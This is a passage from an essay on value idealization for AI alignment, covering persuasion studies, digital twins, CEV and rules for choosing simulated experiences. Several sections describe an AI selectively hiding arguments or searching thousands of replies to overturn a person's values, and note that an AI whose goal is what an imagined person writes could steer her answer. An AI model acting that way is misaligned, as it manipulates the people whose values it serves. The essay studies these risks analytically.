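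Some changes in a person's values are good even though the person can't explain them. After his brother's suicide, a man might find that he can't laugh at certain jokes anymore. He may not be able to say anything against them that he didn't already know. Requiring reasons for such changes would discard much of what people learn from experience and favor those who are good with words.

These criteria seem more useful as warning signs than as definitions. If a woman dreaded a change, can't undo it, can't explain it, and would have ended up believing whatever her persuaders wanted, it is very probably a distortion. If a change passes most of the checks, that is weaker evidence that it isn't one. The egoist novel fails only the checks that require her prior approval, but a rule that always deferred to prior approval would also have protected the slaveholder from arguments against slavery. Whoever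 sets up the procedure will have to judge the novel partly by asking whether egoism is an improvement, which is the sort of question idealization was meant to answer.

### How persuasive is conversational AI?

In the 2025 study of AI persuasion described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues compared people's opinions after a conversation with those of a control group. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, against 8.3 for simply telling them to persuade. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

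About 81 percent of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and only 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people.

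Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. When the AI had to write as slowly and as briefly as debaters who had trained against it, it lost its advantage over them.

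In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all four models tested persuaded people about immigration more than a human advocate did. But the advocate appeared only in a 30-to-60-second video, so the comparison favored the models.

People may not notice when an AI is misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent.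 The condition without feedback is the closer comparison for discussions of a person's own values, because those have no answer key.

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies or answers to factual questions. The studies by Lyu and Teng come closer to measuring values, but they are much smaller.

### When the AI chooses the arguments

Suppose there are 1,000 relevant arguments about how much a woman should give to strangers, and 50 of them would change her mind. If an AI shows her 40 of them, picked at random, there is about a 12 percent chance that it will miss all 50 and her values will look stable. If it chooses which 40 to show her, it can leave out all 50 every time. It could do this without intending to deceive her, for example if it had learned from users' ratings that people dislike unsettling arguments.

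Searching for the most persuasive reply could also make stable values look unstable. In the 2025 persuasion study, one method had the AI draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate. An AI working on a simulated person could try thousands of replies and start again whenever one failed. With enough attempts, it might find a sequence of words that overturns almost any value, just as a blow to the head would. Even if every sentence were true, the change might be due more to the search than to any instability in the person's values.

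The argument test depends on how the AI looks for arguments. One precaution is to fix the rule for choosing the arguments before seeing how she responds. Another is to have equally capable systems argue each side to separate copies of her, much as Lyu and colleagues did with different people. If both copies move about equally far in opposite directions, the persuasion probably explains the changes. If only one moves, that is better evidence about what she values, provided the system that failed to move its copy made the best case for its side.

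## Whether an AI can predict values it has not seen lived

Giving different arguments to separate copies of a woman only works if the AI can tell how she would respond to them. The effects of experiences seem even harder to predict. If L. A. Paul is right that nobody can know what having a child is like before having one, it may seem that an AI could never know how motherhood would affect a childless woman's values.

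But Paul's argument only supports the claim that the woman can't know beforehand what motherhood will be like for her. Someone may still be able to predict how it will change what she values. A doctor who has never taken heroin can predict that a patient who takes it every day for a month will start putting it ahead of his job, because she knows what happened to other people who took it. Similarly, a color-blind observer who watched a thousand Marys leave their black-and-white rooms, and saw 990 of them refuse to go back, could expect the next one to refuse too.

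An observer may even have an advantage, because people seem especially bad at predicting the changes in themselves that they would least want.

### Which parents is she like?

The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion with an argument that also applies to observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an example about childbirth. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous. A pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50 percent chance of finding it miraculous. But suppose only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural call it miraculous. If she plans to decline one, the 50 percent figure doesn't apply to her, and if she is undecided, she doesn't know whether it does. Moss calls the smaller group an *alternative reference class*. To know her chances, the woman has to rule out belonging to such a class, and with parenthood she may have no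 idea which of her traits matter.

An AI would have the same problem. Suppose it has records of 1,000 parents who, before having children, ranked their independence above raising them. 700 of them reversed that ranking after becoming parents. But 100 of the 1,000 closely resemble the childless woman in their work, family and temperament, and only 30 of those reversed it. Both figures are accurate, but the one for all the parents suggests that she would reverse her ranking, while the one for parents like her suggests that she would keep it.

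The AI may not be sure that she belongs with the 100. Of the other 900 parents, 670 reversed their ranking, which is 74.4 percent. If q is the probability that she belongs with the 100, her chance of reversing is

0.3q + 0.744(1 − q).

This is 52 percent if q is 0.5 and 48 percent if q is 0.6. A small change in how closely the AI thinks she resembles these parents would therefore change its best guess about which life she would rank first.

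Narrowing the group further makes the figure less reliable. If only ten of the 100 also share her medical history, and three of those ten reversed, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent. A group that matched her in every respect would contain only her, and it would provide no evidence because she has no child yet.

The 1,000 people in the records also differ from her in that they all had a child. Those who valued independence most and had a child anyway may already have been wavering, so even 30 percent could be too high for a woman who isn't. Randomly assigning people to have children would remove this bias, but nobody does that. Fertility treatment succeeds partly by chance, but the people who try it want a child.

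The reason only some of the 100 reversed also matters. The AI may lack facts that would separate the 30 from the other 70, in which case more data would help. Or the outcome may depend on things nobody could know in advance, such as how well the baby sleeps. Then there is no single answer to how motherhood would change her values, and even the best possible forecast would give her a 30 percent chance of one ranking and 70 percent of the other.

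### Forecasting from other people's lives

The simplest method is to collect records of many people who had an experience and look for patterns. For *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey, with events such as apprenticeships, marriages and diagnoses written out as text. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6 percent of the time. It got both the event and the person's age when it happened right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for the next-best method. It was less accurate for people in their twenties, when a lot happens in most people's lives.

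Records like these can help to predict whether and when a woman will have a child, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether they can predict what she will value afterwards. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used data on more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that machine learning predicts well-being better than the usual statistical methods do. But an accurate prediction of well-being could still miss a change in values, because a woman could rate her life 7 out of 10 both before and after a birth that reversed her ranking.

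To forecast values, researchers would need many people who answered the same questions about their values before and after the same event, including a good number who resemble her. The study of parents' life goals described earlier followed 248 parents. If a tenth of them resembled her, the forecast would be based on about 25 people.

### A language model that answers as someone

Another method is to give a language model a lot of information about one person and have it answer as that person would. Researchers call the result a *digital twin*. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions in that person's place. People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues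 questioned them again two weeks later. In the 2024 version of the study, the twins matched people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own.

The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. Twins that had only demographic details, such as age and race, matched 60.4 percent of people's answers, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3 percent). With the interview, this rose to 69.4 percent, and with both the interview and other survey answers, it rose to 72.8 percent. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. What people say about themselves helps a model imitate their opinions, but it didn't help predict their choices in games played for real money.

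Some of this success wouldn't carry over to an experience the person hasn't had. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A childless woman can't tell an interviewer from experience what she would value as a mother.

Twins did much worse in a broader test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. They scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's. For example, a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 when given no information about them.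 Random answers scored 0.629.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same, and found an average correlation of only 0.20. A twin can therefore score well on accuracy just by giving the answers most people give. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about personality questionnaires, where many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default.

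Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report stronger results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from the same German survey that Liu and colleagues used. On questions the twins hadn't seen, the best versions reached 78.8 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.59.

For idealization, it matters more whether a twin can predict what someone will say later. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the answers that members of a Dutch panel had given before 2023 and asked them to predict the later ones. In one test, GPT-5.4 picked the exact answer 47.8 percent of the time with no information about the person, and 53.1 percent with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The models did worst on topics that depend on lived experience and on people with unusual patterns of answers. If the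 childless woman is in the minority who wouldn't reverse their ranking, she may be one of the people the models predict badly.

### Do the twins change as people do?

A twin's values can change when nothing has happened to it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The people switched sides on a question 8.1 percent of the time. Existing kinds of simulated respondent, run on a Qwen model, switched 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time. A procedure that used these simulated respondents would find values unstable before supplying any argument, fact or experience. This fault seems fixable, since the paper's own method lowered the rate to 7.4 percent.

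Twins can also respond too little to events around them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared twins with people who answered surveys repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the twins the date and what was happening then hardly affected how well they matched the people. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 percent whatever it was told.

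The test closest to the childless woman's case measured personality rather than values. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, gave language models 100 invented characters to play and had each character fill in a personality questionnaire before and after events such as marriage, childbirth and retirement. Earlier research on real people gave an expected direction of change for 27 combinations of event and trait. The characters mostly changed in the expected direction for 14 of the 27, about as many as would be expected by chance. Among characters who changed noticeably after childbirth, the share who changed in the expected direction ranged from 25 to 63 percent, depending on the model. In every model, retirement usually made characters more conscientious, whereas real people tend to become less so.

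The characters also reacted too much like one another. Their changes typically had a standard deviation of 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with a benchmark of 0.5 to 0.8 from research on people. Twins with this fault would repeat the mistake about reference classes by predicting roughly the average change seen in parents for the childless woman, even if she belonged with the parents who respond differently.

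Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, did use real people: 100 members of a British household survey. They updated a separate part of the model for each person as events accumulated over fifteen rounds of questions. The overall pattern of changes between rounds came closer to the real one than when the model had only a fixed profile of each person. But a model could do well on this measure by predicting how many people changed their minds, even if it was wrong about which people did. The researchers warn against using these simulations for important decisions about individuals.

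No study appears to have forecast how a particular person's values would change after a life event and then checked the forecast against that person. Researchers could do this with existing surveys by giving a model a woman's answers up to a year before her first child is born, having it predict her answers two years after the birth, and comparing the predictions with her actual answers. They would also need to compare the model with a simple forecast. If 30 percent of women like her reverse their ranking, a program that always predicts no change will be right 70 percent of the time without using any information about motherhood.

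### A simulation that lives through it

In principle, an AI could simulate the woman's mind in enough detail for the simulation to go through pregnancy, birth and years with a child. Nobody can do this today. Such a simulation would avoid the problem of reference classes, because the evidence would come from her own responses rather than from other parents.

Simulating someone accurately might create a person. Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose pooling the verdicts of many simulated versions of someone, and they warn that if this requires accurate simulations, we may be creating beings to whom we have responsibilities. A simulated woman who can learn what it is like to love a child can presumably also suffer from losing one, and testing how a serious illness would affect her values would mean making her ill.

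Running all 24 orders from the earlier example would require simulating 24 women nursing a dying parent, and covering every order of ten experiences would require millions. Someone who thought there was only a 1 percent chance that such simulations are conscious would still be taking a 1 percent risk of making millions of people suffer. The actual woman might agree to the simulations, but she would be agreeing on behalf of other people.

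If the AI simulated a child well enough for the simulated woman to respond as she would to a real one, the child might be a person too. Once the AI had learned how she now ranks her child against her independence, it would have to decide whether to switch them both off, even though she might by then value the child's survival above everything else.

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer simulation could be conscious, and asking the simulation wouldn't settle it, because an accurate simulation of someone in pain would say it was in pain whether or not it felt any. If a simulation could respond exactly as the woman would without feeling anything, the AI could make its forecast without harming anyone, but someone would have to know before running the simulation that it would feel nothing.

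In a comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky describes a less detailed, abstract model that predicts a person's decisions. The AI would separate what the person wants from what he believes, replace his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. This would work for a man about to drink bleach that he thinks is water. Motherhood is a harder case because it may change what a woman wants as well as what she believes, and the model would have to include how it changes her wants. Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy.

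It isn't clear how detailed a model can be before running it could hurt someone, so a sensible precaution is to use the least detailed model that predicts well enough. Nobody knows yet which models predict well enough, because nobody has tested their forecasts on individuals.

### Would she have any reason to listen?

Suppose an AI correctly tells the childless woman that she would put a child first if she had one. She believes the AI but can't imagine why she would put a child first.

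People often rely on judgments they can't check against their own experience. A color-blind man can take a friend's word that a tie clashes with his shirt, because he already wants to look presentable. The woman considering having a child can use the forecast in the same way, perhaps by looking for a job she could later do part-time. Both are using the information to pursue an aim they already have. An idealization procedure would instead use the forecast to decide which of her aims should count. The forecast alone doesn't justify that, because the hospice volunteer could get an equally accurate forecast that a novel would turn her into an egoist.

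The childless woman also can't learn from the forecast whether motherhood would correct a mistake or only change her priorities, because the mothers it is based on gained their knowledge and their attachment at the same time.

She may have her own reasons to defer to the forecast. If she already thinks mothers are better placed to judge the choice, she can treat the forecast as the view of a better judge. But if she thinks motherhood would turn her into somebody else, the same forecast describes a stranger's preferences. Whether it gives her a reason to defer therefore depends on what she already thinks about the experience, and she could be wrong about that.

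It might help if the AI explained what led 30 of the parents who resembled her to reverse their ranking, and why the other 70 kept theirs. If she recognized herself in some of these accounts, she would have a reason she could assess. But the accounts would then be ordinary information, which could have changed her ranking without any forecast. If she still can't see why she would change, the forecast seems a good reason to look further, perhaps by spending more time with a friend's baby, but not to adopt a mother's ranking now.

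A more vivid forecast could influence her more than it should. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), people facing a major decision talked to realistic, aged images of themselves, one for each option and one for an alternative that the system suggested. These conversations influenced what people decided. If the woman heard an older image of herself describe a daughter she had never regretted having, she might feel that she understood the change from the inside. But the words would come from a language model, and nobody has shown that it can predict such changes. If she then had a child and reversed her ranking, it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had correctly predicted the reversal or helped to cause it.

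## Which experiences an AI-run idealization should include

Even an AI that could forecast the effect of any experience without harming anyone would need to know which experiences to forecast. For the childless woman, obvious candidates include motherhood, a year of night nursing, a religious conversion, a long illness and the egoist novel, and each might change her values in a different way. The existing proposals differ considerably in what they would have an AI simulate, and none contains a full list.

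### What the main proposals would simulate

Yudkowsky included "had grown up farther together" in CEV because he didn't want the AI to predict who a person would become "alone in a padded cell". People influence one another, and some of that influence makes them kinder, so the AI should try to model it. But it may leave some influences out. For example, it needn't search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

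CEV also covers what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, which allows changes that aren't arguments, facts or experiences. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who has decided to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, thinks hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. It then models a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by the plan. An AI could do something similar for the childless woman if she wished she were less afraid of being tied down. Reducing that fear might change her ranking even before she had a simulated child. But CEV doesn't settle whether her extrapolated years should include a child.

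One variant of CEV pools many simulated versions of a person, which start from different ages and develop along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament that votes and makes trades. This avoids most of Sobel's objections, but whoever appoints the members has a lot of power. For example, if every member votes for the life she knows, a parliament of 100 recommends having a child when 60 members have raised children and recommends against it when only 40 have.

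Trading can help, since a member who feels strongly about one question can give way on others. But the result depends on what happens if the members can't agree. In the parliament that Nick Bostrom originally proposed for rival ethical theories, members negotiate knowing that each has some chance of deciding alone if talks fail. Arbital's entry reports an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose one member in a hundred wants to ruin whatever the others value, and that this would be a hundred times as bad for them as getting their way would be good. If talks fail, each of the others can expect at best 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The hostile member can therefore demand almost everything in return for agreeing. The objection concerned groups of people, but one embittered version of the woman could do the same to the other versions.

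Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes an imagined retreat in which a person chooses her own experiments. She can have a copy of herself read the same philosophers in a different order, live as someone of another gender, ethnicity or class, or feel emotions that are new to her. The copies write reports, and if an insight is too hard to put into words, she can let one of them choose her values. The childless woman only gains information if she reads a report by a copy who raised a child, but if she lets that copy decide, she accepts the result of the experience test. She therefore has to ask whether she would still trust that copy's judgment, a question Gloor raises about altered copies in general.

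The retreat would also affect her. Years alone could make her lonely, and any friends she brought along would influence her. Gloor adds that the outside world is paused. Some people devote their lives to fighting poverty because others are suffering now, and they might never form that commitment in a lakeside mansion where nobody needs help.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what to value rather than a list of values. In Christiano's version, a simulated person thinks for a vast length of time in a virtual environment, then writes down what the AI should aim at. The AI can't run a simulation that long, so it has to reason about what the person would write. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible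 consequences, but not an adequate solution.

The procedure would test values thoroughly by argument, but the childless woman would experience motherhood only if she arranged it inside the simulation. Christiano later worried that people in such a situation would be very unlike real people and might reach bad conclusions. He came to prefer consulting people who live ordinary lives under an AI's protection and can pass questions on to later people much like themselves. This approach would include whatever experiences those people happened to have.

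Another problem, raised in a comment on the LessWrong post *formalizing value extrapolation*, is that if an AI's goal is whatever an imagined person finally writes, the AI has a reason to make her write something easy to achieve. It might do this without contacting her, for example if she tried to predict its behavior and based her answer on that prediction.

Recent proposals tend to simulate less. The system that let people talk to aged images of themselves covered only a few futures for each decision. Edelman and colleagues focus on representing people's values and their reasons for holding them. They argue that a theory built only on preferences can't determine what "full information" includes, so the answer has to come from other norms.

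They make a similar point about questionnaires. One could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, so finding out whether she values integrity requires already knowing that it shows up in choices such as truth against kindness. Likewise, nobody can simulate every experience, and picking a few requires some idea of which ones would reveal what she cares about.

### Rules for choosing experiences

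The AI could include only experiences the person would agree to undergo. If the childless woman doesn't want to find out how motherhood would affect her values, the AI leaves it out and she keeps her ranking. This gives her more control than any other rule would. But another woman with the same ranking might agree out of curiosity and end up putting a child first. The two women's idealized values about children would then differ only because one was more curious.

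People may also refuse the experiences that would teach them most. A landlord has good reason to refuse to spend a winter in one of his damp flats if he suspects that doing so would make him feel obliged to repair it. Others, such as babies, can't consent at all. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby has no goal of becoming an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant. Most adults would presumably want the procedure to include growing up, whatever the baby wants.

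Another rule would include experiences the person is likely to have anyway. A woman of thirty-five will probably grow old, lose her parents and fall seriously ill, and it seems reasonable to consider now what she will think then. Motherhood is a harder case. If she has firmly decided against children, she is unlikely to have one, so the AI leaves motherhood out and her ranking stays the same. The rule thus shields her ranking from an experience she avoids because of that ranking. If she is wavering, a small change in her predicted chance of having a child could determine whether the AI includes motherhood.

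Arbital's entry gives two reasons not to simply ask what people will think in a thousand years. A powerful AI would affect what people experienced in that time. If the AI did nothing, they might accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. That outcome could be likely without being a good guide to what anyone should value.

For moral decisions, it may be more important to know what other people's lives are like. The AI could give the person the experiences of those affected by their choices. A healthy man deciding how hospitals should spend their money would experience years of chronic pain and the fear of a patient who will die early without treatment. That seems clearly better than reasoning about both without having experienced either.

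For the childless woman, this rule would include her aging father's life and perhaps the life of the child she might have. Living through that childhood could show her whether the child would be happy, but not how much that happiness should count against her own independence. It is also unclear whose lives to include. Someone who thinks only humans matter would leave out the octopus, and someone who cares about distant generations would add billions of people who don't exist yet. The AI has to decide who matters before it can choose the experiences, but this is one of the questions people hope idealization will answer.

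A representative sample of human lives would make it harder for anyone to pick experiences that suited them. The AI might draw 1,000 lives at random and have versions of the woman live them. But it would need to know which population to sample. Most people who have ever lived were much poorer than she is, and many died as children. Most of the women in that sample who reached her age would be mothers. A sample of women her age in her own city might contain a much smaller share of mothers. If versions of her tended to defend the lives they had led, the choice of population could decide which of her two rankings won.

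People don't necessarily learn the right lessons from common experiences either. In a society that keeps slaves, a representative sample of lives includes many in which people got used to slavery. It is also doubtful that someone born on a medieval farm would be a version of this woman.

Somebody would have to choose which experiences to include even if the AI could simulate every possible one. The woman would have children in some simulations and none in others, have them at twenty and at forty, and lose them in every way a parent can. Even if we set aside moral objections to these simulations and Sobel's doubts about combining so many lives, the full set would include brainwashing, lobotomy and the bliss machine, and leaving those out requires a criterion for distortion.

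It seems more promising to choose experiences for the particular decision. Sobel's reason for idealizing was that people are often wrong about what their options are like, which supports including the options themselves. For the childless woman, these are a life with a child and a life without one, both continued into old age. There is no obvious reason to include a spell in prison. If her decision clearly affects other people, the AI could add some of their experiences too. Each experience would then be included for a reason that doesn't depend on which values it produces. But her idealized values might vary from one decision to the next, and in this case she would still have both of her rankings.

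### Who chooses the rule?

The woman could choose the rule herself, using her current attitudes. But she may be undecided, drawn both to trying everything and to protecting what she already loves. Even if she has a firm view, it's unclear why her opinions about procedures should have authority over all her other values, since they are only more of her attitudes. Giving them that authority would also make them infallible, because nothing the procedure produced could count against them. If she favored a rule and then learned that it would end with her abandoning her father, she might reasonably reject the rule for that reason, but then the rule wouldn't be the final authority on what she values.

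Letting her *idealized* attitudes choose is circular, like asking a club to pick its voting system by a vote held under the best system.

Adding checks may not solve this problem, since each check seems to need another. Even if ten copies of the woman thought about each step for a thousand years before approving it, a hundred copies might notice something the ten had missed, and nobody would have checked the copies themselves.

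Judging a procedure by its results doesn't solve the problem either. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he asks us to imagine Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. A judge from the present could block moral progress in the same way. Arbital's entry adds that programmers shouldn't keep redefining CEV until they get an answer they like, because after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws they couldn't see.

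The hope is that the choice of procedure won't matter much. If many reasonable procedures led to roughly the same values, nobody would need to justify choosing one over the others. Someone might bet on convergence even without much confidence, reasoning that she gains a lot if it happens and loses nothing otherwise.

Gloor's analysis of a closely related bet, that there is a single true morality, suggests that this holds only for some people. A person with no settled view, to whom every choice of values looks arbitrary, has little to lose by reflecting further, but someone with convictions could lose them. Gloor compares the person with convictions to a marathon runner who knows that sprinters have an equally good claim to be athletic. The runner has no reason to pause her training until everyone agrees on what fitness is.

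Gloor distinguishes between *conservative* reflection, in which people guard some of their convictions, and *open-minded* reflection, in which they learn as much as possible before forming any. A conservative version of the childless woman would treat her independence as settled and use the retreat to work out its details, while an open-minded version would be willing to give it up. Gloor thinks that neither approach is always better and that hardly anyone should go to either extreme. Open-minded reflection has to become more conservative as it goes on, or it would never produce an answer.

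Gloor mainly argues that designing the experiments already requires many judgments, and that someone who trusts herself to make them may be equally entitled to trust some of her moral convictions. People are probably more used to thinking about basic moral questions than about how to arrange a series of virtual lives. One objection is that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice that they were taking part in something terrible. Gloor accepts that people who don't yet understand their options should stay open-minded.

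He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concludes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now." On this view, the woman can't discover by running more simulations whether a mother's ranking has authority over hers. At some point she has to decide whether to give it authority. She could likewise refuse to follow a respectable procedure if she learned that it would make her cruel.

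This seems right about the choice of procedure, because each attempt to derive that choice from something else led back to another choice. She can still be mistaken about what mothers' lives are like, or commit herself to something that her own stronger convictions rule out. But an AI can't calculate the decision for her. It has to ask her, and her answer may depend on how it phrases the question.

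### What to do when the tests disagree

Some disagreements are fairly easy to settle. The man who took the herbal tablet may have reasoned flawlessly from a false belief, so the AI should follow what he wanted once he was informed. The AI also shouldn't always defer to experience. A traveler who has been robbed may come to distrust everyone from the city where it happened, and argument can show him that he would never judge his own neighbors that way.

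Both of the childless woman's rankings survive argument and information, so those two tests give no reason to prefer either ranking and don't count against the third test, lived experience.

Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. If an AI predicts a 30 percent chance of one ranking and a 70 percent chance of the other, there is a lot of spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

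Two of these measures, muddle and distance, don't fit the childless woman very well. She would be content with either life, which is almost the opposite of muddle. Distance measures how hard a result is to explain, and her disagreement may have little to do with explanation. She can fully understand that mothers put their children first, but no amount of education or argument would make her agree.

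Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for distant selves to warn people than to command them. His example is an 80 percent chance that humanity's remote future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the prediction became too uncertain, an early version of the AI would leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down. He called these measures ad hoc, and soon after drafting the rules about influence, he decided those rules might not belong in CEV's starting design.

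A warning can amount to a command, as "don't stay childless" amounts to "have a child". Yudkowsky would probably judge such advice by how much of the future it rules out. Advising the woman against an irreversible sterilization this year rules out very little, so a simulated mother's opinion could reasonably count. Telling her to have a child rules out most of the lives she is considering, so it should require much stronger evidence.

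The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would give each of her selves some weight. On his approach, a person choosing between lives takes a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value each one:

V(life) = w₁ · past + w₂ · present + w₃ · future.

When a woman is deciding whether to have a child, her future self is different in each possible life. The mother she would become rates the life with a child, and the older childless woman she would become rates the life without one. Past selves can count because they made sacrifices for projects that the present self might abandon.

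Suppose her selves at twenty-five, now and at sixty would all rate the childless life 7 out of 10, and would rate the life with a child 4, 5 and 9 respectively. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on those three selves, the childless life scores 7 and the life with a child scores 6.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the childless life still scores 7, but the life with a child scores 7.3.

The weighting has the advantage that no self's verdict automatically overrules the others. But the answer depends on the weights, which people might reasonably set differently. The weighting also assumes that a 9 from the mother means the same as a 9 from the woman today. A self who had spent years in the bliss machine would rate that life 10, so the AI would still have to decide which future selves to leave out.

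Arbital's entry takes a more practical approach to conflicting preferences. In its example, a person prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Someone who wanted to help her could offer all three at once and see which she picked, or work out which she would enjoy most. They could let her choose and only make sure the pizza wasn't poisonous. Or they could ask what she would want them to do once she understood that her preferences were circular. If her answer depended heavily on how this was explained to her, they could use one of the other methods instead.

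Letting the childless woman rank her options herself seems best. The AI could still correct her factual mistakes, tell her how parents like her had changed, and warn her about outcomes that nearly all her possible selves would regret.

Yudkowsky similarly wants CEV to keep options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made. For the woman, this might mean helping her to freeze her eggs or to find work that she could later combine with a child. Keeping her options open favors the life she already leads for now, because she can postpone having a child but can't undo having one. If she waits until she is too old to have a child, she will have lost the option, and the AI should tell her so while she still has time to choose.
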